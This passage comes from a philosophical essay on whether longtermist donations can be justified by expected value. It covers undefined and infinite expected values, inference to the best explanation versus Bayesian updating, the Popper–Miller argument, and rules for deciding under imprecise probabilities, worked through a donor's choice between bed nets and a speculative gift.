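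The result depends on ignoring equal shares at both ends. If Wilkinson ignored twice as much at the bad end as at the good end, the value of the Aquila game would grow without limit. He replies that only equal shares give every symmetrical gamble the value at its centre. That requirement is sensible, but he still has to add it. His extended theory also breaks the common axiom that mixing two options with the same third one should not change which is better. He accepts this because he has shown elsewhere that any theory that keeps the axiom must give up something else very plausible.

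On this theory, if the distant future is more likely to be good than bad, even a tiny increase in the probability that life survives until then is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. So the repair makes longtermism more extreme, and many readers will see it as fanaticism. But if the distant future is more likely to be bad, preventing extinction is worse than doing nothing, and if good and bad are equally likely, the two options are equally good. A donor whose credence in a good future fell from 50.1 to 49.9 percent would have to switch from accepting any finite loss to ensure survival to accepting any finite loss to prevent it, even though nobody has evidence that could settle a credence about the distant future that precisely.

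### Infinite worlds

In Wilkinson's model, the future always has a finite value, but its expected value is undefined. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) consider the possibility that the universe contains infinitely many people. If it already contains infinite value, saving a life does not change the total.

They reply that people can compare two such worlds by adding up the differences. Suppose these are the levels of well-being of the same people in two possible worlds:

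| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A − B | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both totals are infinite, but A is better by 1. For risky options, Tarsney and Wilkinson compare each person's chances of each level of well-being and ignore anyone whose chances are the same under both options.

This deals with most of the infinities that physicists take seriously. On some theories, for example, random fluctuations will keep producing conscious brains forever, even after the stars have burned out. What people do today might affect which of these brains appear, but nobody can predict how, so the probability that any particular brain appears is the same whatever anyone chooses.

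It doesn't deal with infinities that people might deliberately create. Our descendants might learn to make new universes or to run infinitely many computations in a finite time, and preventing extinction would make that more likely. If everyone in the new population would have a good life, raising the chance of its existence from 50 to 51 percent would be an infinite improvement, which would strengthen the case for longtermism. But if the population would contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, the differences between raising the chance and leaving it alone have no definite sum, and the two options may be impossible to compare.

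Tarsney and Wilkinson think this is how infinity is most likely to damage longtermism. If such cases proved common, people would have good reason to abandon the moral theory behind it, perhaps for one that discounts the future or ignores very small probabilities. Tarsney and Wilkinson still find their theory more plausible than these alternatives. But they admit that nobody has yet found the right way to extend it, and that until someone does, the worries "cannot be totally allayed".

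### Whom the problem hurts

The Pasadena game is a problem for expected value theory in general. Cotton-Barratt remarked that once the long-run effects of bed nets are included, Shivani is comparing "NaN" ("not a number") with "NaN". Masrani therefore can't use the argument from undefined expected values to show that she should have bought nets.

Longtermists are more exposed to the problem of undefined expected values than most people, because an expected value can be undefined only if there is no limit to how good or bad the outcomes might be. Someone who counts only the next hundred years can reasonably assume such a limit, since only so many people can live in a century. Discounting the future avoids the problem less reliably because, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out, anyone who gives some credence to extreme enough growth can still end up with an undefined total.

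A longtermist can also set a limit on the value of the future, as Greaves and MacAskill did in their restricted estimate. Cotton-Barratt expected the argument for longtermism to hold even with such a limit. But a longtermist who uses only a restricted estimate has to ignore larger futures that she can't rule out, which a strict Bayesian isn't supposed to do. The problem is therefore worst for people who insist on a credence for every possibility and put no limit on the value of the future.

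Cotton-Barratt asked Masrani whether he would drop his complaints if the universe were certain to be finite, and said he didn't think Masrani should. Cotton-Barratt was right, because whether an expected value is defined is a separate question from whether its probabilities are well supported. The probabilities in the Pasadena game could hardly be better explained, since they come from a fair coin, but the game has no expected value. Shivani's expected value of 100 lives is well defined, but she still has to defend the probabilities used to calculate it.

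## Whether explanation and Bayesian updating are rivals

The probability axioms give no reason to prefer one consistent set of credences to another. Explanationists look for a reason in data or a good explanation, and they treat explaining and assigning credences as rival ways of reasoning. Academic philosophers have argued for decades about whether the two are rivals. Some of these philosophers are also known as explanationists, but they think a theory is more likely to be true if it explains the evidence well, a view Deutsch would reject.

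### Inference to the best explanation

Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier separately proposed that an undiscovered planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Neither man had statistics on how often a stray orbit means a hidden planet. They inferred the planet because it explained the orbit better than the alternative, that Newton's very successful theory was false.

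Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) sets out the textbook version, in which a person lists the candidate explanations of her evidence and infers that the best one is true. Philosophers disagree about what makes an explanation good, but they usually mention simplicity, generality and fit with established theories. Deutsch's requirement that an explanation be hard to vary could be another criterion.

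The textbook rule fails when the true explanation isn't among the candidates. In 1859 Le Verrier explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, and astronomers searched for it for decades. The right explanation was Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls a conclusion like Vulcan "the best of a bad lot". Some philosophers therefore require the best explanation to be good enough in its own right. Theo Kuipers would infer only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the other candidates.

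### A bonus for good explanations

In 1989 van Fraassen argued that Bayesians have no room for inference to the best explanation. If explanatory merit counts for something beyond ordinary updating, a person has to give the best explanation more probability than Bayes' theorem does, and he argued that this exposes her to a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, describes an urn that makes the loss easy to work out. It holds three balls, either two violet and one green or two green and one violet, and a player thinks the two mixtures equally likely. She draws a violet ball, which the mostly violet urn explains better. By Bayes' theorem, her credence in that urn should rise from 1/2 to

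(2/3 × 1/2) ÷ (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

If she gives the better explanation a bonus of 1/6, she gets

(1/3 + 1/6) ÷ (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 3/4

If she had drawn a green ball, she would have become 3/4 sure of the mostly green urn. Suppose a ticket pays $12 if the ball she draws has the urn's majority colour. Before the draw, she thinks it has a 2/3 chance of paying, so she will sell it to a bookmaker for $8. After the draw, whatever the colour, she thinks the chance is 3/4 and will buy it back for $9, so she is certain to lose $1. Van Fraassen learned the general result from the philosopher David Lewis, who proved that a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for anyone who plans to depart from Bayes' theorem.

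Igor Douven, the main defender of the bonus, replies that a person can reach the same conclusions without the loss if she starts from different credences and then updates in the ordinary way. Pettigrew calculates that in the urn case, with a bonus of 1/6, she would have to believe that an urn with two violet balls out of three yields a violet ball three-quarters of the time.

Douven also argues that a rule can be worth having even if a bookmaker could exploit it. In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2018), he claims only that some versions of the inference are faster and more accurate than Bayes' rule in some contexts. He tested this by simulating draws from an urn of ten balls, with 1,000 runs of 500 draws for each possible mixture. For every mixture, a player was most likely to reach a credence of 0.9 in the truth on an earlier draw with the bonus than without it.

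Pettigrew answers that this kind of speed is easy to achieve. A player could ignore the first nine draws and then, on the tenth, become certain that the urn matches her ten draws exactly. She would be fast whenever she was right, but she would often be wrong and would never correct the mistake. He also generalises Peter Brown's 1976 theorem. Updating by Bayes' theorem will lead a person to choices that are, on average and judged by her present credences, at least as good as those she would make under any other rule.

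Pettigrew has the stronger argument in this exchange, but the dispute about longtermism doesn't depend on it. Douven's bonus is added to credences a person already has, so it can't apply to anyone who follows Masrani and declines to have credences about the far future.

### Explanation as a source of credences

Most philosophers who want to combine explanation with Bayesian reasoning don't add extra credence to a hypothesis for explaining the evidence better. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine what credence a person should start with, and often it doesn't determine how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis (the "likelihood"). Peter Lipton proposed in 2004 that she should use explanatory merit to set both. Philosophers call this view compatibilism.

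Likelihoods can reproduce much of Deutsch's criterion. The tilted-Earth theory implies that the midday sun over Athens at midwinter is 29 degrees above the horizon, to the nearest degree. A rival theory that could accommodate any whole number from 1 to 50 equally well would give 29 a probability of 1/50. Observing 29 therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the tilted Earth over the rival by 50. Leah Henderson argued in 2014 that Bayesian reasoning often favours better explanations in this way without anyone having to build in the preference.

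Likelihoods can't distinguish between two theories that make the same predictions. Someone who thinks the world is real expects the same experiences as someone who thinks a demon is deceiving her. If the real world is the better explanation of those experiences, a Bayesian can reflect this only by giving that theory a higher credence at the start.

Michael Huemer and Jonathan Weisberg, both writing in 2009, used explanation to choose starting credences more systematically. Some Bayesians apply a principle of indifference, giving rival possibilities equal credence when they have no reason to favour any. The resulting credences depend on how they divide up the possibilities. If the options are "extinct before 2100" and "not extinct before 2100", extinction gets 1/2. If the options are extinction by pandemic, extinction by AI, extinction by nuclear war, and survival, extinction gets 3/4. Huemer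 and Weisberg think explanatory considerations favour some divisions over others. Huemer, for instance, would apply the principle to the factors that explain an outcome rather than to the outcome itself.

That is a reason to distrust both ways of dividing up extinction, since each lists results, but it doesn't supply a better way. To find one, we would need to know what determines whether civilisations survive. According to the encyclopedia, Weisberg himself admits that his proposal does not yet go very far.

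It also describes a difficulty for Lipton. Two people might give the best explanation of some data the same high starting credence, one because it explains the data well and the other for no reason. On the mainstream subjective view, all starting credences that obey the probability axioms are equally good, so the second person has done nothing wrong. An explanationist will think, plausibly, that this is a serious fault in the subjective view.

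Good explanations can also mislead. The encyclopedia cites a 1991 survey of experiments in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event tended to overestimate its probability. A vivid account of how civilisation might end could therefore raise a reader's credence in that outcome too much.

### Whether explaining the evidence adds to it

Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, deny that explanatory merit is evidence at all. Let O be an observation, H a hypothesis, and E the claim that H would explain O if both were true. They hold that once a person knows O, learning E should not change her credence in H:

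P(H | O and E) = P(H | O)

Roche and Sober use smoking as their example. Suppose that 80 percent of people who got lung cancer after the age of 50 had been heavy smokers. A doctor with a new lung cancer patient should then be about 80 percent confident that the patient smoked heavily. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the craving for cigarettes and the cancer, in which case smoking would not explain the cancer. Roche and Sober say that the doctor's estimate should be 80 percent whether Fisher was right or wrong.

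They also reject using explanatory merit to set starting credences. The hypothesis that a man smoked heavily explains a lot if he gets lung cancer and very little if he doesn't. They see no reason for this explanatory merit to raise or lower the hypothesis's probability before anyone knows whether he will get cancer.

Climenhaga (2017), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, replies that the doctor can rely on the records only because they are evidence of some connection between smoking and cancer. Say that 30 percent of the whole population smoke heavily. If the pattern in the records were pure coincidence, she should expect it to stop, and her estimate for the new patient should be 30 percent. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of coincidence, her estimate should be

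0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

When she learns that smoking causes cancer, her credence should rise to 80 percent, so the explanation has added something. Roche and Sober, in *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?*, describe this as a slightly different case from theirs and stand by their thesis.

The amount of data accounts for much of the disagreement. With a million records, nobody would take coincidence seriously, and the gap between the two estimates would almost vanish, as Climenhaga accepts. But it matters a great deal whether anything connects the past cases to the next one when there are few records, so Deutsch is right that a record alone is not a reliable guide. The doctor still doesn't need an explanation that is hard to vary. Fisher's gene would justify her estimate as well as the true explanation does, and she doesn't have to know which is correct.

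In *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, McCain and Poston argue that an explanation can matter even when it leaves a credence unchanged, by making it more resilient to new evidence. Two people might each give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, one because she has examined it closely and the other because she knows nothing about it and thinks every bias equally likely. After ten heads in a row, the second person should put the chance of another head at 11/12, while the first should hardly move. Shivani's 1 percent chance of a world government is like the second person's 50 percent. An expected-value calculation treats the two credences alike, although the difference would matter to a donor who could wait and learn more before giving.

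### Popper and Miller's proof

Popper denied that evidence ever makes a theory probable, however well the theory explains it, and Deutsch agrees. Bradley (2017), in *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory*, says that Deutsch rejects probabilistic accounts of confirmation in favor of a Popperian one, in which people drop a theory when it fails to explain something that a rival explains. Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, offered a mathematical argument for Popper's position. If the argument works, it counts against every Bayesian who claims to learn from experience, including those with excellent reasons for their credences.

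Write s(h|e) for the support that evidence e gives to hypothesis h, meaning the change in its probability:

s(h|e) = p(h|e) − p(h)

The proof divides h into two parts:

1. The hypothesis h is logically equivalent to "(h or e) and (h or not-e)".
2. At least one of those two claims must be true, so their probabilities add up to 1 + p(h). After someone learns e, they add up to 1 + p(h|e).
3. Subtracting the first total from the second gives s(h|e) = s(h or e|e) + s(h or not-e|e).
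4. Since e entails "h or e", learning e raises the probability of that claim to 1. Its support is 1 − p(h or e), which is never negative.
5. The claim "h or not-e" is false only if e is true and h is false, so its probability starts at 1 − p(e)(1 − p(h|e)). After someone learns e, it is p(h|e). The change is −(1 − p(h|e))(1 − p(e)), which is negative unless p(e) or p(h|e) is 1.

For example, an oil company plans to drill two wells. Let e be "the first well has oil" and h be "both wells have oil", so that h entails e. If p(e) = 0.5 and p(h|e) = 0.4, then p(h) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The company strikes oil in the first well:

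| Claim | Before | After | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| h: both wells have oil | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| h or e: the first well has oil | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| h or not-e: both have oil, or the first is dry | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

Popper and Miller regard "h or not-e" as everything in a hypothesis h that goes beyond the evidence e. Since e always counts against "h or not-e", they conclude that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond that evidence.

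The algebra is correct, but critics object to how the proof divides the hypothesis. The company would say that the part of h that goes beyond e is "the second well has oil". If the chance that only the second well had oil was 0.05, the probability of oil in the second well rose from 0.25 before drilling to 0.4 after. The company has learned something about a well it hasn't drilled, which Popper and Miller say cannot happen. The claim "both have oil, or the first is dry" became less probable because the company ruled out a dry first well, which had been the most likely way for the claim to be true.

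Popper and Miller would not accept "the second well has oil" as the part that goes beyond e, because it and e both entail that at least one well has oil. They require that part to share no content with e. But any claim that shares no content with e must be true whenever e is false, so their definition guarantees that learning e can never make it more probable. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* makes the related criticism that the proof is only as good as its account of the content that goes beyond e. Popper and Miller replied that finding a better account was a problem for believers in induction, but the burden was on Popper and Miller because they claimed to have a proof.

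Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, objects to Popper and Miller's argument even if we accept their division of the support into two parts. He constructs two cases in which the evidence has the same logical relations to the hypothesis and the support for "h or not-e" is −0.2. In one case the support for "h or e" is +0.3, so the total is +0.1. In the other it is +0.1, so the total is −0.1. If the positive part were purely a matter of deduction, as Popper and Miller claim, it could not differ between cases with the same logical relations.

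Bradley thinks that Bayesians can absorb Popper's method, because they already give zero credence to any hypothesis that rules out what people have observed. They can also compare the hypotheses that survive. He infers that they can solve any problem that Popper's followers can. An explanationist would object that the additional credences used in this comparison are made up, and so give Bayesians no advantage.

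### Theories nobody has thought of

Bayesians have more trouble with theories that nobody has thought of yet. If an astronomer in 1859 had divided all her credence among the explanations of Mercury's orbit that she knew, she would have given relativity a credence of zero, and no later evidence could have raised it. The standard remedy is to give some credence to a catch-all hypothesis like the one Greaves and MacAskill recommend.

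The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the difficulty with this remedy, which is that a catch-all makes no definite predictions. Suppose the astronomer gives Vulcan a credence of 0.8 and the catch-all 0.2. She then makes an observation that has a probability of 0.5 if Vulcan exists. Her new credence in Vulcan should be

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2x)

where x is the probability of the observation if the truth is something nobody has thought of. If x is 1, her credence falls to 0.67. If x is close to 0, it rises almost to 1. She has no way to estimate x, so she can't tell whether the observation counts for or against Vulcan.

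Scientists can often work around this, because the odds between two known theories don't depend on x. Kuipers's version of inference to the best explanation also needs only a comparison between known candidates. But a donor calculating an expected value needs a probability and a value for every outcome, and the probabilities have to add up to 1. Shivani's catch-all covers every technology, institution and moral idea that people might come up with over millions of years. She would have to estimate how likely and how good the resulting futures are, and how her gift would affect them.

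The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that researchers repeatedly failed to think of theories their successors accepted. His argument is a reason to give the catch-all hypothesis a substantial credence, but it doesn't provide any of the other numbers.

Deutsch doesn't need a catch-all hypothesis to judge theories, because he asks only whether the known rivals have failed. But he still needs some attitude to unknown theories when he acts. An engineer who builds a bridge using the best available physics assumes that no undiscovered effect will bring it down. She has good grounds for assuming this, because many similar bridges are standing. Neither Deutsch nor a Bayesian has comparable grounds for making the same assumption about a plan that has to work for a million years.

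### Which Bayesians the objection affects

Since Popper and Miller's proof fails, the explanationist objection affects only Bayesians who cannot give a reason for their choice of credences, such as a subjective Bayesian who thinks that any consistent starting point is acceptable. She may still act on her own credences, but she has given nobody else a reason to act on them.

Some more cautious Bayesians apply the theory only when they can set starting credences with some objectivity, or when they expect enough evidence to make the starting credences unimportant. Neither condition holds for the far future, so these Bayesians would reject Shivani's calculation without relying on Popper's or Deutsch's arguments.

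A compatibilist can answer the question because she has to give explanatory reasons for her credences, and other people can criticise those reasons. She still gives weak reasons a little influence, which the Oort cloud example suggested is more reasonable than ignoring them.

But nobody has a procedure for turning explanatory merit into a precise probability. What people know about nuclear weapons may justify saying that the chance of a nuclear war this century is well above one in a million. Shivani could not use comparable reasoning to choose between her original inputs and the lower ones that would favour bed nets.

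## How to decide without expected values

Shivani has to decide what to do with her $10,000 even if she can't turn what she knows into a precise probability. Masrani and Deutsch would have her decide by criticism, without putting any number on the far future. Some philosophers and policy analysts would let her use a range of probabilities instead of one, or limit how much weight she gives an uncertain calculation.

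### Deciding by criticism

Deutsch advised Walker to act on the explanation whose rivals have failed criticism. Masrani recommends inventing new options and letting others criticise them. In *The Credence Assumption*, he also suggests designing systems that can withstand bad decisions. He takes this idea from Popper, who asked how a democracy can remove bad rulers without violence instead of how to make it perfectly representative.

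Shivani could apply this by paying grants in instalments. She would ask the recipients in advance what would count as failure, and stop paying if it happened. A network of laboratories that tests sewage for new viruses could fail visibly within a year, by missing an outbreak that hospitals noticed. A grant to improve a world government that may exist in 2100 probably couldn't fail visibly in her lifetime. So she has a reason to prefer the laboratories without assigning any probabilities, although she still wouldn't know how much good either grant would do.

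Masrani also argues that nobody should want a perfect decision rule. He imagines a machine that knows every consequence of every action and gives its owner orders every ten seconds through an implant behind the ear. He expects most people to find this repulsive, because the owner would have no reason to think critically again. But few Bayesians claim to have a perfect decision rule, and Shivani's calculation is much easier to criticise than a hunch because she wrote down each of its inputs.

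Deutsch is less hostile to decision theory than Masrani. When Walker asked him in 2022 about Binmore's criticisms, he said he was not aware of "having any quarrel with Bayesian decision theory". He objected to Bayesian epistemology, the view that people learn by raising their credences in true theories. He can therefore accept expected values wherever a good explanation supplies the probabilities. It is harder to say what he would do when the stakes are high and no good explanation supplies them.

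### A bridge that may not be sound

Suppose engineers have a good explanation of why a road bridge is safe. They know the load on each cable, and their measurements fit the theory. One of them suspects that an unfamiliar kind of corrosion is eating the cables from the inside. Her colleagues have answered most of her arguments, but they can't explain some noises the bridge's sensors picked up. If she is right, the bridge could fall with 200 people on it. Closing it for a month would cost $5 million.

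It would be reckless for the engineers to leave the bridge open because it looks sound. A simple reading of Deutsch's advice about the motorway implies that they should, but he probably wouldn't want them to.

He has several ways to avoid it. The noises are a problem for the accepted explanation, so the engineers should open a cable and look. They could also create a new option, such as banning lorries until the inspection is finished. Both are good ideas, but the engineers still have to decide whether to let cars cross in the meantime.

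As with fire insurance, Deutsch could appeal to the more general explanation that engineers make mistakes. That justifies safety margins and inspections, but engineers can't use it to decide which suspicions to act on. Nobody can completely rule out sabotage or a hidden flaw in the steel of any bridge, so if engineers closed a bridge for every such possibility, no bridge would open.

The engineers can rank the corrosion theory above sabotage without numbers, since the noises are some evidence for it. That ranking is enough to choose between two precautions that cost the same and would prevent the same loss, but not to decide whether to spend $5 million on closing the bridge. If the engineers put the loss from a collapse at $2 billion, closing it is worthwhile when the chance of a collapse that month is above one in 400. They don't need an exact credence, but they do need to judge whether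 the chance is higher or lower than that. So the explanationist rule can recommend insurance only if the person using it judges, at least roughly, how likely the rival explanation is.

The advice to keep mistakes correctable is more useful when the possible loss is human extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Deutsch's case for asteroid defences is an example. But correctability alone is not enough to decide when to stop spending.

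### Ranges of probability

Some philosophers agree that weak evidence can't support precise probabilities but still want to use probabilities in decisions. They represent a person's belief with a set of probabilities, called imprecise credences. The philosopher James Joyce compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise credence in everything.

Suppose bed nets would save 3 people for certain. Shivani can't say exactly how much the longtermist gift would change the probability of a future containing 10¹⁵ lives, but she thinks the change lies between −10⁻¹⁴, if the gift backfires, and 10⁻¹³, the size of her original estimate. Multiplying by 10¹⁵ gives an expected effect between −10 and +100 lives. Committee members who expect the gift to save more than 3 lives prefer it, and those who expect fewer prefer nets.

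Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe several rules for acting when a committee is divided. The conservative rule permits an option only if every member ranks it first. Neither of Shivani's options meets this condition, so she has no permissible option. The liberal rule permits an option if at least one member ranks it first, so she may choose either.

A rule called maximality permits an option unless every member agrees that some particular alternative is better. With two options, it usually gives the same answer as the liberal rule. The two rules can differ if Shivani can also split her money evenly between nets and the gift, losing the equivalent of 0.1 lives to paperwork. Splitting is worth 1.4 lives plus half the value of the gift. No member ranks it first, so the liberal rule forbids it. But the most optimistic member prefers splitting to nets, and the most pessimistic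 prefers it to the gift, so maximality permits it.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) counts this as a fault in maximality but still finds the rule plausible. The rule is attractive because it doesn't require a preference from someone whose beliefs support none.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more decisive rule in 1989. Under maximin expected value, a person judges each option by the lowest expected value that any committee member assigns it. That value is 3 for nets and −10 for the gift, so Shivani buys nets. She would still buy nets if every member but one put the gift at 100 lives.

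The Hurwicz rule combines the lowest and highest expected values. If Shivani gives the highest a weight of w, the gift scores

100w − 10(1 − w) = 110w − 10

This is more than 3 when w is above about 0.12. So she would need to be very pessimistic to choose nets, and she can't work out from her evidence how pessimistic to be. Mogensen and Thorstad object that both maximin and Hurwicz ignore all committee members except those at the extremes.

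### Good enough in most cases

Analysts who advise governments under deep uncertainty often prefer robust satisficing. The decision-maker first asks what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the option that would achieve it in the widest range of circumstances (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, *What Makes A Good Decision?*, 2011).

At RAND, Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed a method for deciding without expected values, called Robust Decision Making. In 2000, David Robalino and Lempert used an early version to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. They built a model of people choosing technologies and used a search program to select 1,611 plausible combinations of its inputs. Then they measured each policy's "regret", or how far it fell short of the best policy, in a range of scenarios. The combined policy could do better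 than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technologies became cheaper as more people used them or people learned about them by trying them.

Analysts then look for scenarios in which the leading policy fails, and may change the policy and start again. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of a flood-defence study in which a first round of analysis suggests new arrangements of walls. This process is a systematic version of the critics' advice to create new options. It also lets people argue over a policy's weaknesses before they agree on any probabilities.

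Shivani can apply robust satisficing to her committee by asking how many members think an option is good enough. Suppose the members' estimates for the gift are spread evenly between −10 and +100 lives. If saving 1 life is good enough, all of them approve of nets and 90 percent approve of the gift. If she requires 10 lives, nobody approves of nets. Analysts at RAND usually require small regret instead. With a regret limit of 5 lives, only members who estimate the gift at 8 lives or less approve of nets.

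The table also includes the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in 1966. It favours the option that the most members rank first.

| Rule | Nets | Longtermist gift | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | not permitted | not permitted | none |
| Liberal or maximality | permitted | permitted | either |
| Maximin expected value | 3 lives | −10 lives | nets |
| Hurwicz, with equal weights | 3 lives | 45 lives | gift |
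| Domain criterion | 12% rank it first | 88% rank it first | gift |
| Satisficing, at least 1 life | 100% approve | 90% approve | nets |
| Satisficing, at least 10 lives | 0% approve | 82% approve | gift |
| Satisficing, regret of 5 lives at most | 16% approve | 93% approve | gift |

Mogensen and Thorstad compare the domain criterion to an election in which each voter names one candidate. Such elections can go wrong when similar candidates divide the vote. If Shivani could give to any of eight nearly identical research groups, each might be the first choice of 11 percent of the committee, and nets would win with 12 percent. Under robust satisficing, members can approve of all eight groups, so the vote doesn't split.

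This works only if the standard for "good enough" stays the same when the list of options changes. A limit on regret does not meet this condition, so Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed standard. They add that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better. If people discovered that a runaway greenhouse effect was about to make the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could stop it, no policy would have any regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

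They also raise a serious objection to counting committee members at all. To say that 90 percent approve, Shivani has to decide how much weight to give each part of the range, which looks like assigning probabilities to the probabilities. If she does that, she can average the whole range. An even spread from −10 to +100 averages 45 lives, so she has a single expected value again, and it favours the gift.

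Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that she can resist this if no member of the committee is the correct one. The shares then measure how widely the committee supports an option, not the chance that a given member is right. They are unsure how many people this reply will persuade. It fits badly with the way analysts talk about "unknown" probabilities, which suggests that there is a correct probability. Someone who counts possible futures instead of probabilities also can't give this reply, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

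Robust satisficing also lacks the kind of record that an explanationist might ask for. Lempert and his colleagues wrote in 2006 that people must test whether their method leads to better decisions. But the method is recent, and nobody has yet seen how long-term policies chosen with it turn out.

### Cluster thinking

Charity evaluators have to compare bed nets with much more speculative projects. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by co-founder Holden Karnofsky, describes two ways to do this. A sequence thinker makes her best guess at each step of one calculation and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of the uncertain ones, however large the values they imply.

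Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. His sequence thinker halves her estimate for vaccination twice, to allow for optimistic evidence and for doubts about the organisation. She cuts her estimate for space research by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent in turn, partly because it is speculative and because such charities have a weaker record. That leaves a quarter of the vaccination estimate and 1/8,000 of the space research estimate. Space research still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the original estimate for vaccination.

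These cuts wouldn't change Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion about AI, though they look severe. Even with their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety did 4,000 times as much good per dollar as nets, so it would still do twice as much after the cuts.

A cluster thinker would treat the large estimate as one argument among several. Karnofsky says that if an argument is uncertain enough, a claim that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another should get no more weight than a claim that it is 10 times as good. In Shivani's case, the explicit calculation favours the gift, but there is better evidence for nets, they have a better record, and she could find out if they weren't working. She would probably buy nets, and she wouldn't need to settle on a probability for a world government to do so.

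Karnofsky's main argument is that one bad input can ruin a long calculation. The economist Robin Hanson defended freezing people's bodies after death, in the hope of reviving them, with an estimate based on ten conditions, each given a probability of 50 to 80 percent. If one of those probabilities should have been one in 100,000, his estimate was at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky also observes that successful forecasters tend to combine several models. If one model's answer differed from the others' by a factor of ten billion, these forecasters would suspect a coding error.

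A later forum essay with the same title as Masrani's accepts Bayesian reasoning but uses cluster thinking to argue against Greaves and MacAskill. The essayist compares a donor to an investor who thinks Indian shares will rise but keeps a mixed portfolio, because investors who act on such hunches usually do badly. A Bayesian can agree, since she should start with a low credence that she can beat the market. The essayist would still fund well-supported work on existential risk, but not, for instance, a group of lawyers drafting a model treaty on space settlement.

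Unlike a ban on unsupported probabilities, cluster thinking gives a poorly supported argument some influence, but it has no rule for how much. Karnofsky admits that his method can give equal weight to "Charity A seems like the better organization" and to the claim that Charity B's goal is 200 billion times as important. A longtermist could fairly object that he chose those weights as freely as Shivani chose her probabilities.

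### Indecision and unwelcome information

Maximality is too permissive to help Shivani much. If nets saved 99 people instead of 3, she could still choose the gift, because one committee member estimates that the gift would save 100. Defenders of the rule can say that she has no reason to prefer either option, but a minister who had to justify her budget to parliament would probably want more guidance.

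Maximin avoids indecision, but Freitas-Groff points out that it can make people averse to information, a problem he takes from the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. A version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows how. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Shivani can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow", and a winning bet pays $90. Since 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow, that bet has an expected value of $60. The expected value of "red or yellow" could be as low as $30, because there might be no yellow balls. Shivani therefore chooses "black or yellow" under maximin.

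Now suppose someone draws a ball and offers to tell her, for free, whether it is yellow before she makes her final choice. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, it is red or black. There might be no black balls, so the lowest value of "black or yellow" is now $0. The lowest value of "red or yellow" is $30, because even if all 60 other balls are black, a third of the balls are red. So she would switch to "red or yellow".

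She knows in advance that if she accepts the information, she will in effect end up with "red or yellow", which she currently values at only $30. She would therefore pay up to $30 not to be told. Someone who maximised expected value using a single set of probabilities would never pay to avoid free information in a case like this. This result would be especially awkward for followers of Popper, who want people to seek out whatever might show that they are wrong.

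These rules don't reliably lead away from longtermism either. Most of the decisive rows in the table favour the gift. Freitas-Groff adds that maximin may favour a longtermism focused on preventing suffering, because people who use maximin act on the most pessimistic probabilities. Suppose the most pessimistic member of Shivani's committee sees a 1 percent chance of a lasting tyranny with 10¹⁵ people whose lives are not worth living. A different gift that cut this chance by 10⁻¹³ would prevent 100 such lives in expectation. If no other member gives either option a lower value, then under maximin Shivani should choose that gift over nets, which save 3 people.

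### Cluelessness

The figure of 3 people saved for certain by nets counts only the nets' direct effects. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that if people judge actions by all their consequences, they have almost no idea which actions are best. Mogensen illustrates the problem with a German priest's story that his predecessor, Johann Kühberger, had as a boy saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

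Bayesians can reply that nobody can foresee such things and that good and bad surprises are equally likely, so they cancel out in expectation. Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that this works only for some cases. A stranger who pulls a boy from a river has no more reason to expect him to become a tyrant than a great doctor. But people have particular reasons to expect bed nets to have both good and bad indirect effects. Saving children may make the future population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children, and a larger population might be good or bad. Private donors who pay for nets may also affect local health services and politics. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and suggests that imprecise credences may be the right response.

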